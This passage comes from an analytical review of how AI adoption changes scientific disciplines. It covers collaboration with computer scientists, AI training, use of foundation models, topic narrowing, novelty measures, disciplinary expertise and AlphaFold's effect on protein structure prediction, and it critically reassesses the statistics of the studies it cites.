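Only about 54% of first-time AI users published on AI again. Those with more computer scientists on their first AI paper were slightly less likely to do so, while those whose co-authors had AI experience were slightly more likely to. Perhaps the computer scientists did the technical work and then left, taking the skill with them. If so, a field could produce thousands of AI papers while few of its permanent members learned the methods.

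These findings are associations, and matching can't remove every other difference between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't. For example, a scientist who already likes working with large datasets tends both to know computer scientists and to adopt AI. The sample is also narrow. Bianchini and colleagues began with about 1.28 million first-time users but excluded most of them because they needed complete records and publications from before and after the first AI paper. Medicine, biology, chemistry, physics, psychology and materials science make up 95% of the sample, so we can learn little from it about a historian who works alone.

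Access to a supercomputer made no clear difference overall, although it did in chemistry and medicine.

### Career stage and training

The importance of first-time authors suggests that the most junior members sometimes bring AI into a laboratory. A doctoral student who took a machine-learning course, for example, may teach the supervisor. The adopters in the matched sample were more experienced, with a median of nine years between their first publication and their first AI paper, but Bianchini and colleagues had excluded anyone with fewer than two earlier papers.

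Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering AI adoption patterns from big academic graph data*, compared AI adoption across career stages in 18 disciplines from 2006 onward. The most active adopters were generally researchers moving from early to middle career. This is plausible, since researchers at that stage trained recently enough to have encountered the methods and are established enough to choose their own projects. In physics, chemistry and materials science, young and senior researchers had similar interests in AI, which should make it easier for them to work together.

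Kim and colleagues also found large differences in how the natural and social sciences take up AI, and suggest that researchers in economics and business could act as a bridge between the two. This is reasonable because economists already share statistical methods with natural scientists and research topics with sociologists. Evidence that sociologists have learned AI from economists would have to come from joint papers or shared courses.

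In South Korea, by contrast, Song and Kim found that AI research has two hubs, the social sciences and interdisciplinary research. They compared the keywords of AI papers in the country's national citation index. AI research in these two areas and in engineering drew more on outside knowledge than AI research in medicine and the natural sciences did. Researchers in all disciplines shared tools but applied them to their own subject matter.

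Future members of a field need to be taught AI if they are to use it without hiring help. Gao and Wang estimated from 4.2 million university syllabi how much AI each discipline teaches. They compared this with how much the discipline uses AI, measured by the AI phrases in its papers, and with its potential benefit from AI. They scored potential benefit by comparing what a field does with what AI can do, using verb-noun pairs from titles, such as "detect object" or "extract feature".

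In disciplines other than computer science, mathematics and engineering, the correlation between AI teaching and AI use was 0.49, and between AI teaching and AI's potential benefit 0.26. Neither differs reliably from zero. Gao and Wang take this as a sign that AI training doesn't match what most disciplines could use. Kellogg Insight summarizes the result more strongly, saying that scientists in most disciplines lack the skills to use AI correctly.

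The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The reported probabilities imply that only 14 disciplines remained, so the margin of error for the correlation with use runs from −0.05 to 0.81, and the true relationship could be absent or strong. A correlation also can't show whether there is enough training. If every discipline taught a tenth of the AI its researchers needed, teaching and need would correlate perfectly, but researchers in every discipline would still lack skills. Syllabi also leave out online courses, summer schools and what students learn from one another.

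Bianchini and colleagues cite more direct evidence of a shortage, from a *Nature* survey of more than 1,600 researchers. Of those who had tried AI, 80% named a lack of skills or skilled people as an obstacle to using it more. Those who had never tried it mostly said it wasn't useful for their research.

An earlier version of Gao and Wang's study, *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), suggests that the gap makes collaboration between subject specialists and AI researchers especially valuable. A field that relies on collaboration can leave its degree programmes unchanged, which would fit the retention account rather well. A field that adds machine learning to every doctoral programme moves closer to convergence, at least in training.

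### AI experts and ordinary scientists

*AI in Science*, a review chapter by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), presents a model in which some scientists are experts in using AI and the others are "ordinary". In the model, better AI raises a field's output by less where experts are a smaller share of its scientists.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that in a field of 100 scientists, an ordinary scientist produces one result a year and an AI expert produces two. A better tool then raises each expert's output to three but doesn't help anyone else. The field's total output rises from 110 to 120 (9%) if it has ten experts, and from 150 to 200 (33%) if it has fifty. Two fields that receive the same tool at the same time can therefore diverge in output, and the one with few experts has a growing reason to train or hire more.

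This looks like pressure toward computer science, but another part of the chapter points the other way. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into asking a question, having an idea, producing designs to test (such as candidate molecules) and testing them. They write scientific productivity as the product of the four stages:

$$\omega = \alpha\beta\gamma\delta$$

where α stands for questions, β for ideas, γ for designs and δ for tests. Since the terms multiply, an improvement in one stage makes the others more valuable. If AI doubles γ, any given improvement in testing adds twice as much to the total as before. A laboratory with plenty of promising designs may gain more from another person who can run experiments than from another programmer.

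Agrawal and colleagues mention a case in which AI seems to have increased demand for a field's traditional skills. Cavalli (2024) found that after the arrival of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

The chapter's model also assumes that human judgment will stay important at some stages over a period of about ten years. The case for hiring biologists depends on this assumption.

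### Whether generative AI replaces the computer scientist

Most of this evidence comes from a period when using AI meant writing code. Chatbots accept instructions in ordinary language, so scientists without AI training might now be able to do without an expert. *This Time Is Different* (2026) argues that this has already begun. It compares generative AI with two earlier waves, deep learning and natural language processing, using 4.8 million publications from 1950 to 2024.

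Generative-AI papers fall into two groups, 16,674 that name tools, such as ChatGPT, and 84,367 that name algorithms, such as "self-attention". At least one author had a computer science affiliation in 19.8% of the tool papers, compared with 37.6% of the algorithm papers, 37.4% of the deep-learning papers and 47.4% of the language-processing papers. Tool papers averaged 3.05 authors and algorithm papers 4.32. Tool papers were also more evenly spread across 22 academic fields, with a Gini coefficient of 0.451 against 0.656 for algorithm papers.

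Generative AI also grew faster, by 33% to 69% a year depending on the starting year. Deep learning grew by 13% to 18% a year, and language processing by 19% to 21%. In 2024, humanities papers on generative AI outnumbered those on the two earlier waves combined.

The main weakness is that a paper can name a tool without using it. An article about students who cheat with ChatGPT counts as a tool paper, as does an essay on whether ChatGPT can be an author. *This Time Is Different* notes that many papers since 2022 study the effects of generative AI, but still treats the whole group as users.

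Papers that only discuss ChatGPT could account for nearly all of the drop in computer science affiliations. Suppose that half of the tool papers only discuss ChatGPT, and that 5% of those have a computer scientist among the authors. If the other half use it and have computer scientists as often as deep-learning papers do, at about 37%, the average would be 21%. That is close to the observed figure, even though the example assumes that generative AI has not replaced any computer scientists.

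The smaller teams have similar explanations. Commentary generally needs fewer authors than an experiment, and a larger share of the tool papers come from the humanities and social sciences, where teams are small anyway. The mix of fields doesn't fully explain the difference, because within individual fields the median tool paper had fewer authors than the median algorithm paper, or the same number. *This Time Is Different* suggests that AI is reversing the long growth of scientific teams, but this comparison is between two kinds of AI paper. Showing a reversal would require comparing tool papers with similar papers that don't involve AI.

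The growth calculations start at different points in the technologies' histories. For generative AI, the calculation starts between 2010 and 2018, close to the technology's beginning, when percentage growth is almost always fast. For deep learning, it starts between 1995 and 2005, and 95% of the papers come from a single search term, "neural networks", which researchers had already been using for decades. Comparing each technology's first five years would be fairer.

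It is easier to accept that more kinds of researcher now write about AI, often without a computer scientist, than that they can carry out AI-based research alone. Searching titles and abstracts is a poor way to test the second claim, because a sociologist who has a chatbot write the code for a regression will seldom mention it in the abstract.

### Using a model as it comes, or changing it

A better approach is to look at what researchers do with a particular model. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for foundation models in *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*. These models are expensive to train, but other people can reuse them for many tasks. They include chatbots, older image-recognition systems and AlphaFold. The team collected 268,694 papers that cite at least one foundation model. They used a language model to classify each citation, based on the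 surrounding sentences, by whether the researchers only mentioned the model, used it unchanged or customized it, usually by training it further on their own data.

Counting every paper that cites a model, without reading the sentences, would have overstated actual use by 141% over the most recent five years. In 2024, about 0.9% of all publications used a foundation model unchanged and 0.4% customized one.

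The distinction is a rough measure of skill, since customizing a model requires preparing training data, choosing settings and checking that it works on new cases.

| Field | Papers using or customizing a foundation model, 2024 | Share of these that customize, 2019–2024 | Most-used model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | 34% | 43% | BERT (text) |
| Computer science | 18% | 42% | ResNet (images) |
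| Law | 3.3% | 49% | BERT (text) |
| Biology | 2.8% | 28% | AlphaFold (proteins) |
| Medicine | 1.5% | 48% | ResNet (images) |
| Chemistry | 1.4% | 14% | AlphaFold (proteins) |
| Psychology | 1.0% | 37% | BERT (text) |

Medical and legal researchers who adopt a foundation model customize it at least as often as computer scientists do. This makes sense, because a network trained on holiday photographs has to learn to recognize tumours, and a general language model may handle contracts badly. Chemists customize least. AlphaFold, which its developers had already adapted to a scientific problem, accounts for 65% of their use. So how much computing skill a field needs depends partly on whether somebody else has built a model for its data, and a field with a good specialized model can use a lot of AI without changing much.

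The figures for linguistics are probably inflated, because the database can assign a paper to several fields, and many papers counted under linguistics will be computer science papers about language. The customization shares may also be somewhat high. Trišović and colleagues estimate that 47,900 papers across all fields used a model unchanged in 2023 and 19,800 customized one. That puts the customization share at 29%, well below the shares for five of the seven fields in the table. Either customizing had become less common by then, or the field figures are too high.

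If researchers keep moving to closed models, fewer of them will need to know how to train one. Researchers customized 42% of the open models (those anyone can download) they adopted, but only 23% of the closed ones. Use of closed models, many of them very large commercial language models, grew by 336% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 20% for open models. Open models have still made up 92% of adoptions since 2019.

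Team sizes don't yet show researchers working alone. Papers that used larger models had slightly more authors, whereas one would expect fewer if powerful models were replacing colleagues. The relationship is very weak, with model size explaining only about 2% of the variation in the number of authors, and it may arise simply because richer laboratories have both bigger teams and bigger models.

### Agents that write the code

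These publication records end in 2024, before AI agents that write and run their own code were widely used. Agrawal and colleagues describe agents that can carry out a complex analysis of gene activity almost instantly. This used to be a job for a bioinformatician, who was usually a biologist's link to computer science. If such agents are reliable, AI papers may no longer need the extra author that Bianchini and colleagues found on them.

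The biologist would still have to notice when the analysis is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues expect researchers to remain responsible for telling real discoveries from artefacts of the software. This takes knowledge of both the experiment and the method. Someone who knows that two batches of cells came from different suppliers may see at once why a program found a striking difference between them. But recognizing that a model was tested on its own training data takes computing skill, and a biologist who has never trained a model may not think to check.

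Counts of job advertisements and joint appointments would show which of these skills departments hire for, but none of the studies above includes them. If departments stop asking for programming because agents do it, fields will look less like computer science in their training and hiring. Their standards could still become more like those of computer science, since an agent makes it easy to run twenty models on a dataset and report the one with the best score, even for a researcher who has had no contact with computer scientists.

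## How AI affects the problems researchers choose and the expertise they use

A field could change if its members began to choose different problems, even if its vocabulary, reading habits and membership stayed the same. A marine biologist might drop a question about a deep-sea animal with only forty known specimens and take up one about plankton, for which she has ten million photographs. AI could also change what her training is good for, if a program sorted the plankton without using anything that biologists know about them. There is a good deal of statistical evidence on the choice of problems, but much of it can be interpreted in more than one way. Work on expertise consists mainly of philosophical argument and a few interviews.

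### AI papers cover less ground

Hao and colleagues used their 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences to ask how wide a range of topics AI papers cover. From each science they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random and converted them to embeddings with SPECTER2. They then calculated each sample's centroid, c, and measured how far the most distant paper lay from it:

$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

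Here p_i is the vector of paper i. The team drew samples of equal size, because a larger sample is more likely to include an outlying paper, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI papers also clustered more tightly around particular topics, so a few outlying papers can't account for the whole difference.

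The 4.63% is a difference in distance, not the share of topics that AI users have abandoned. It also compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science with AI and science without it. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but this happens only if researchers give up other topics to work with AI, rather than adding AI papers to their field's existing research. AI papers made up just 0.75% of the total, so the range of each science still depended almost entirely on other papers.

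Any group of papers that share a method, such as mass spectrometry, would probably cover less ground than the rest of their field. The embeddings may make AI papers look even narrower than they are, because they encode an abstract's mentions of AI along with its scientific topic. Suppose all vectors have the same length, and a component common to AI papers makes up 9% of the squared length of each AI paper's vector. Distances among the AI papers then shrink by about 4.6%, even if the papers cover exactly the same range of biological or chemical topics as the others. Comparing AI with another widely used method would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

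### Data and careers

Hao and colleagues found that AI is more common in topics with more available data. Its use had almost no relationship to a topic's popularity, the earlier impact of its papers or its funding priority. They worry that research will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily scarce.

The University of Chicago, where co-author James Evans is a sociologist, describes scientists who use AI as migrating toward areas with abundant data. It's also possible that few scientists changed what they study, and that researchers already working in those areas were the first to find AI useful. Testing this would require following the same scientists before and after their first AI paper to see whether they changed topic.

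Using AI may also depend less on large datasets than it did. Researchers need thousands of labelled photographs to train a network to recognize plankton, but they can try an already trained language model on a question with little data. In ScienceNews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, Evans says AI cannot yet handle some classes of problem, and the article adds that this may change.

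Scientists may also choose problems that suit AI because they expect AI to help their careers. In the six sciences, researchers who had used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who hadn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists with an AI paper first led a project after an average of 7.33 years, 1.37 years sooner than the others. (Hao and colleagues treat the last author of a paper as its leader, which is the convention in most of these fields.)

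Much of the difference in output could come from how AI users are defined. Scientists count as AI users if they have written at least one AI paper, and those who write more papers have more chances to do so. If 90 scientists write two papers each and ten write twenty each over the same period, and every paper has the same 0.75% chance of using AI, the AI users will average about eleven papers and the others fewer than four, a threefold difference even though AI has had no effect on anyone's output.

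Hao and colleagues tried to address this by comparing scientists whose early careers were similar, and concluded that AI itself contributes to the advantages because they remained. The comparison helps, but scientists who start out alike can diverge for other reasons, such as a better-funded laboratory, and those who publish more are still more likely to have an AI paper. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

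The 1.37-year figure has a different weakness, which is that it leaves out scientists who were still publishing after 2022, because their careers were unfinished. Someone who began in 2014 and had stopped by 2022 can't have waited more than eight years to lead a project, while someone who began in 1984 could have waited thirty. Most AI papers are recent, so AI users are more likely to have started late, and this alone would shorten their average wait. But a long wait also leaves more time to write an AI paper, which biases the comparison the other way, and it isn't clear which bias is larger. AI users were also more likely to become leaders at all (45%, or 13.64% above the rate for others), but this difference had a p-value below 0.2, a lenient threshold, in only four of the six sciences.

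Estimates of the citation advantage depend on what researchers adjust for. AI papers in the six sciences received 98.7% more citations a year than other papers. In a 2025 working paper for the European Commission, Bianchini and colleagues compared about three million papers from 80 fields and adjusted for field, year, number of authors and references, international collaboration, and whether the paper was a review. After these adjustments, AI papers had only about 3% more citations. The two studies cover different fields and define AI papers differently, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the raw advantage has little to do with AI.

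AI could affect which problems researchers choose even if using it doesn't help their careers. A doctoral student who notices that AI users get more citations and lead projects sooner has a reason to look for a topic that suits AI, even if AI didn't cause their success.

AI may affect how people acquire expertise. In the same data, AI papers had 5.57 authors on average and other papers had 6.90. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, with 31% fewer on AI teams. If AI does the work that junior scientists used to do, fewer of them will learn a field's craft by doing that work. However, the earlier study of first-time AI users compared papers by the same scientist in the same year and found more authors on the AI papers. The smaller teams may therefore be due to differences between the scientists who publish AI papers and those who don't, rather than to an effect of AI on team size.

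### Papers that follow up on AI research

Hao and colleagues also measured whether the papers that cite a given paper cite one another. If n papers cite it, and k of the possible pairs among them are linked by a citation, then

$$\text{follow-on engagement} = \frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

If ten papers cite the same paper, they form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs have a link, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers, which in this example would mean about seven links instead of nine. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which researchers gather around a popular AI paper, pay little attention to one another and may duplicate one another's work.

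At least two explanations are less worrying. The first is that measured engagement can fall simply because a paper has more follow-up papers. If each follow-up paper cites two of the others on average, engagement is 21% with 20 follow-up papers but only 10% with 40, because the number of possible links roughly quadruples while the number of actual links doubles. AI papers receive about twice as many citations as other papers, and the formula doesn't adjust for this.

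The other explanation is that AI papers have a more varied readership. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing an AI paper ranged 3.46% more widely around it than those citing other papers. A radiologist and a geologist who cite the same image-recognition network have no reason to cite each other. Papers that use any useful general instrument, such as the ultracentrifuge, would probably show the same low engagement with one another.

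As evidence of duplication, Hao and colleagues report that, among follow-up papers, the most similar pairs without a citation between them were much closer in content than the most similar pairs with one. But their sample contained about 539 million pairs without a citation and only 52 million with one, and the most similar pairs in a group ten times as large will normally be closer in content. The comparison also covers follow-up papers in general, not just those that cite AI research.

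### When narrowing would make a field more like computer science

None of these measures compares a field with computer science. For example, if all astronomers started studying planets around other stars, astronomy would narrow but would not become more like computer science.

Narrowing would count as convergence only if the favoured problems also came with benchmarks, as AI researchers prefer. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI users probably owe their success to better results on recognized benchmarks. If so, natural scientists have begun to reward what computer scientists reward. They didn't measure this, but one could check by counting the papers on each topic that judge a method by its score on a shared dataset.

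The rest of the field would also have to move to data-rich problems. If only AI users do, the field has two research agendas, as the separate-community account predicts.

In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI could narrow how researchers work as well as what they study. As Bianchini and colleagues summarize the argument, AI is so efficient that the kinds of research best suited to it may crowd out the others and leave science with monocultures. In farming, a monoculture gives high yields but is vulnerable to a single disease. Messeri and Crockett add that researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.

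A narrower range of topics is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it, because biologists could study fewer topics and still use many methods, or use a single method on many topics. Publication records also can't test the claim about what researchers believe. And a monoculture need not resemble the field its method came from, as the spread of the significance test showed.

### Topics, linear models and retractions

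*When AI Meets Science* has evidence on both topics and methods, and covers more fields than Hao and colleagues did. OpenAlex assigns works to topics, and in most fields the five most common topics account for a share of AI works about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other works. The gap is smaller in education, nursing, computer science and the agricultural and biological sciences. This measure doesn't use embeddings, so it is a useful second piece of evidence that AI research is concentrated on fewer topics.

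But it has a similar flaw, because some OpenAlex topics are about AI, such as "Machine Learning in Materials Science". Materials scientists who apply machine learning to steel, glass and batteries may all be classified under that one topic, while colleagues who study the same materials in other ways are spread over several. Some of the concentration would then come from how OpenAlex defines its topics.

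The findings on methods don't fit the idea of a monoculture well. Between a third and a half of AI works also report a linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, compared with about a quarter of works that use other methods. In a few fields, more than half of AI works do. Castro-Torres and colleagues infer that AI has mostly joined the existing framework of quantitative research rather than replaced it. This weakens Méndez Isla and colleagues' argument that prediction is displacing inference across the sciences.

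But a regression can serve different purposes in a paper. A doctor may keep to the standards of medicine, using logistic regression to estimate how strongly smoking is associated with a disease and a neural network only to read the scans. Another may follow the usual plan of a machine-learning paper and run a logistic regression merely to report that the neural network beat it. *When AI Meets Science* counts both uses the same way, so its figures show that linear models have not disappeared, but not whether researchers now use them for different purposes.

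The same study found that more than half of AI works were cited within three years in every field except education. In most fields, this share was over 20 percentage points higher than for works that report no method. Castro-Torres and colleagues call this citation advantage unwarranted, partly because journals also retract AI works more often. The gaps in retraction rates are largest in the social sciences and humanities, where AI works had higher rates in every field. In education, the rate reached 12.3 per 1,000 AI works. In dentistry, it was 0.92 per 1,000 for AI works and 0.44 for works that use other methods.

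Retractions affect about 1% of AI works even in education, so they are weak evidence of whether the other 99% deserve their citations. They can also come in batches. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi alone retracted more than 8,000 papers after it discovered manipulated peer review. If such batches included many papers on AI in teaching, they could raise the rate for education for reasons that have little to do with ordinary researchers who use AI.

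In the physical sciences and engineering, AI works had the highest retraction rate in only four of 17 fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues see a divide between fields that both develop and use AI and fields that only use it. Perhaps authors and referees who build models are better at noticing when one has gone wrong. If so, a field that adopts AI without learning much computer science publishes more errors as a result, and has a practical reason to learn more.

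### New combinations and new terms

Studies of novelty appear to contradict the idea that AI narrows research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compares about 698,000 papers that use AI with 430,000 that don't, from 2004 to 2024. It measures novelty in two ways. A paper has high recombinant novelty if it is among the top 10% in its field for citing journals that other papers rarely cite together. It has object novelty if it introduces a phrase that no earlier paper used and at least one later paper reuses.

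They then estimated how much more likely AI papers were than similar papers without AI to achieve each kind of novelty and to be among the 10% most cited papers over ten years. The table gives the differences in percentage points for each of the three modes of use.

| Mode of use | Rare combinations of sources | New phrases | Most cited 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | +19.1 | +2.3 | +8.7 |
| Adaptation | +12.0 | +10.2 | +11.6 |
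| Foundational | +10.3 | +7.3 | +8.6 |

Researchers who apply AI without modifying it make the most unusual combinations, while those who adapt it to a problem in their field introduce the most new terms. Ding and colleagues attribute the new terms to the work that adaptation requires. A chemist who redesigns a network for molecules has to connect ideas from both fields and often needs new words for the result.

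A biologist who applies a computer vision program to cells has to cite both computer vision and cell biology, so her paper will score as a novel combination whether or not it contains a new idea. Ding and colleagues say that this may partly or even largely explain the first result. The result for new phrases in tool papers is also less secure, because the small advantage in the table appears only after adjustment for the number of phrases in the abstract, the field, the year and other characteristics. Before any adjustment, 17.9% of tool papers introduced a new phrase, compared with 22.4% of papers without AI.

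New phrases aren't always new ideas either. Bianchini and colleagues used the same kind of measure in their 80 fields, and their examples of new words from AI papers include DeepDTA and ClassyFire, which are names of software, and Screen4Care, the name of a screening project. Some of their new phrases, such as "protein concavity", look more like concepts. People who adapt a model usually name it, so adaptation papers may score higher on this measure even when they don't change how a field thinks.

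Across the 80 fields, AI papers had about 12% higher odds than other papers of introducing a new phrase and 22% higher odds of introducing a new combination of phrases. Their odds of being among the 1% most cited papers were about 40% higher. The results varied widely by field. AI papers on cancer imaging and drug targets did better than other papers on both novelty and citations. In human genetics, AI papers had more citations but little advantage in novelty, and in project estimation they showed little gain or a loss.

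Bianchini and colleagues suggest that AI helps most in "rough" fields, where ideas are scattered and researchers have trouble connecting them. They measure a field's roughness by how unusual the combinations of references in its papers are. Drug research, which draws on chemistry, genomics and pharmacology, is rough by this measure, while workflow management is smoother. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it doesn't account for other differences between fields, such as the amount of data. They also note that some of their fuller estimates partly conflict with the explanation. Many of the 80 fields were chosen because AI was already common there, so the finding that most fields benefit doesn't apply to science as a whole.

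Research can become more novel and narrower at the same time, because a paper is novel if it differs from earlier research, while a group of papers is narrow if its members resemble one another. For example, ten cell biologists might study ten different processes, each with a different technique, and then all switch to classifying microscope images with neural networks. Each new paper would score as novel if it combined sources that cell biologists rarely cite together, but the ten papers would be much more alike than the old ones.

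This account also explains why Bianchini and colleagues found that AI papers lay slightly farther than other papers from the most similar paper of the previous five years. Papers in a new group can be close to one another but far from earlier work. As the group grows, later papers should have close predecessors and score as less novel. Splitting the novelty results by year would show whether this is happening.

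### Solving a field's problem without its expertise

Biologists who learned some AI can combine the two fields in a new way, and so can computer scientists who learned almost no biology. Duede (2025) argues in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* that this difference matters. He defines disciplinary creativity as creatively applying a discipline's expertise to a problem that the discipline values. Physicists who designed a vaccine using only statistical mechanics would be creative, and immunologists would value the vaccine, but the physicists would not be using immunologists' expertise.

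Duede, who also led *Oil & Water?*, illustrates the argument with two cases from mathematics. The first is the four colour theorem, by which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. A computer can't check every map, because there are infinitely many. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that every map in a certain standard form contains at least one pattern from a finite list. A computer then verified that none of these patterns could occur in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists. Mathematicians planned the proof, and the computer did steps that they could in principle have done by hand. Duede concludes that the computer extended their expertise.

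The second case is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points in n dimensions, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points add up to zero. Sums are taken coordinate by coordinate, and multiples of 3 count as zero. In two dimensions, for example, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n, and the number of candidates grows far too quickly with n for a computer to try them all.

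In 2023, researchers used a language model to search for large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. They had trained the model further on computer code but not on mathematics. They gave it a partly written program, and it wrote the missing function, which ranks points by how useful they would be in the set. The completed program built a set, and a checker confirmed that the set obeyed the rule and scored it by size. The system then gave the best programs back to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, the system had found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

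According to Duede, only the checker contained any knowledge of the problem, and the same system works on quite different problems if someone replaces the checker. Experts in combinatorics, the branch of mathematics that includes cap sets, value the result, but their expertise did not produce it. He concludes that AI displaced disciplinary creativity in this case, and that this could let us solve more problems while making them less valuable to pursue.

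The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because mathematicians' knowledge still played a part, though a smaller and different one than in 1976. Somebody decided to build the set point by point in order of priority, which is a mathematical idea. The team also included Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician well known for his work on cap sets. The winning answer was a short program that other mathematicians can read, and if they find a general construction in it, they will be using their expertise after the discovery rather than before it.

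Duede's definition also doesn't specify who has to apply the expertise. A language model trained on mathematical papers can now write a proof that uses the discipline's own lemmas and techniques without any mathematician applying them. Duede didn't need to distinguish a discipline's knowledge from its experts when discussing the vaccine and the cap set, because both were missing. If a model writes proofs using number theory, number theorists may have less to do even though their field's body of knowledge remains intact.

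The method behind the cap set result also needs a program that can score a proposed answer quickly and reliably. Many problems in mathematics can be scored this way, but no program can do the same for a historian's explanations of what caused a revolution. This kind of displacement should therefore be most common in fields whose problems can be scored automatically. If Hao and colleagues are right about benchmarks, AI research also tends to concentrate on such problems. If a field came to prefer them, its researchers would be choosing the problems that least require their own expertise.

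Even then, the field might not become more like computer science, because outsiders could solve a few of its problems while its members turned to others. It would become more like computer science if it started treating the building of such systems as part of its own work, and training and promoting people for it.

The results on modes of use offer a rough test of the argument beyond mathematics. If adapting a model to a field's problem requires more of the field's own expertise than running an existing one, adaptation papers should contribute more that is new to the field. They do introduce new phrases at a higher rate. And when Ding and colleagues left out computer science papers, tool papers no longer led adaptation papers in work that is both highly cited and based on unusual combinations. These results support the argument only weakly, because a new phrase may just be the name of a program,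 and adapting a model may rely mostly on computer science skills.

### Which skills scholars expect to keep

Expertise can also decline because people stop practising it. Duede recalls the fear that calculators would make mathematicians lose their feeling for numbers, and thinks it was probably justified. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same precedent, because schools shifted their attention from hand calculation to number sense and competence did not collapse. Both may be right, since Duede is thinking of people like Gauss and von Neumann, whose exceptional intuition came from a lifetime of mental arithmetic, while a study of school pupils measures ordinary competence.

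*Ascertaining Learning* describes two possible futures for mathematical skill. People may lose it, or they may apply it to other tasks, namely turning a vague situation into a mathematical problem, judging whether an answer is plausible, and understanding and criticizing proofs. The second future depends on AI remaining weaker than people at those tasks, or on people valuing them regardless.

For *Visions of Disciplinary and Education Futures with Generative AI*, Solyst, Ko and Shapiro interviewed 17 scholars at a large public university in the United States about what they expect from generative AI. The paper gives the number of disciplines as 15, though its table lists 14. The interviews revealed five stances: resistance, skepticism, uncertainty, incrementalism and transformation. Several scholars held more than one, and some argued with themselves during the interview.

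Many of them said that AI can't do what is central to their discipline. The law scholar mentioned building rapport with clients and exercising judgment when the facts are messy. The linguist objected that language models capture only how word forms are distributed, which is not what linguists mean by meaning. The economist doubted that AI could yet write a paper for one of the field's five leading journals. A computer scientist expected students to need less knowledge of the mechanics of coding but just as much understanding of software design. On the whole, they thought AI could handle mediocre work in their fields, but not the foundations or the best work.

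Such judgments can change quickly. The chemist would have called AI "garbage" a year earlier but had since completely changed their mind. People also have an interest in believing that their skills are irreplaceable, and the interviews record what they expect rather than what they do in the laboratory or archive.

Solyst and colleagues found no clear mapping between disciplines and stances, but most disciplines were represented by only one person, so the study could hardly separate a discipline's view from an individual's. The reasons people gave are more informative. The linguist's objection rests on a theory of meaning and the lawyer's on what clients need, so both judged AI by the standards of their own disciplines, as the retention account would predict. However, the participants were known on campus for thinking about AI, and colleagues who simply use it may not judge it this way.

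Not all of them wanted to protect the boundaries of their field. The chemist worried that researchers using AI models trained only on chemistry would never learn from them that physicists had been working on a similar idea. The boldest plans came from the arts rather than from science and engineering. The drama scholar wanted universities to fund their most experimental artists to work together using AI, and expected this to create new links between theatre and other arts.

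## Biology: prediction from large shared datasets

Predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein is one of the clearest examples of a research problem that a computer can score automatically. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. But finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), and fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have an experimentally solved structure.

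A computer cannot feasibly find a protein's shape by testing every possibility. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Testing them all at 10^13 a second would take 10^34 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

### The database, the contest and AlphaFold

Since the early 1970s, structural biologists have deposited the molecular structures they solve in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. Journals have required this since the 1990s. The archive now has around 250,000 entries.

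In 1994, computational biologists started a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which takes place every two years. Experimentalists supply the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes they have solved but not yet released. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the experimental results. The main score is

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

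where P_d is the percentage of amino acids that lie within d ångströms of their experimental positions when the two shapes are aligned as closely as possible. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. Hill and Stein report that the winners' average rarely passed 40 until 2016. AlphaFold, from the company DeepMind, reached nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. Assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

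AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often has to be offset by a change at the other. The model learned from the Protein Data Bank how such patterns correspond to shapes. It outputs coordinates for the protein's atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. DeepMind released the code and about 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and predictions for over 200 million proteins a year later.

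The shared dataset, hidden answers, single score and ranking used in the CASP contest are all familiar from computer science. But computational biologists set up the contest 24 years before DeepMind entered it, so this part of biology had its benchmark before the deep-learning boom. The contest also relies on laboratory work for every correct answer, and its organizers still appeal to experimentalists for new targets.

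AlphaFold2 most clearly displaced the expertise of computational specialists. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post about the 2020 contest, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote that the system made at least parts of their research programmes obsolete.

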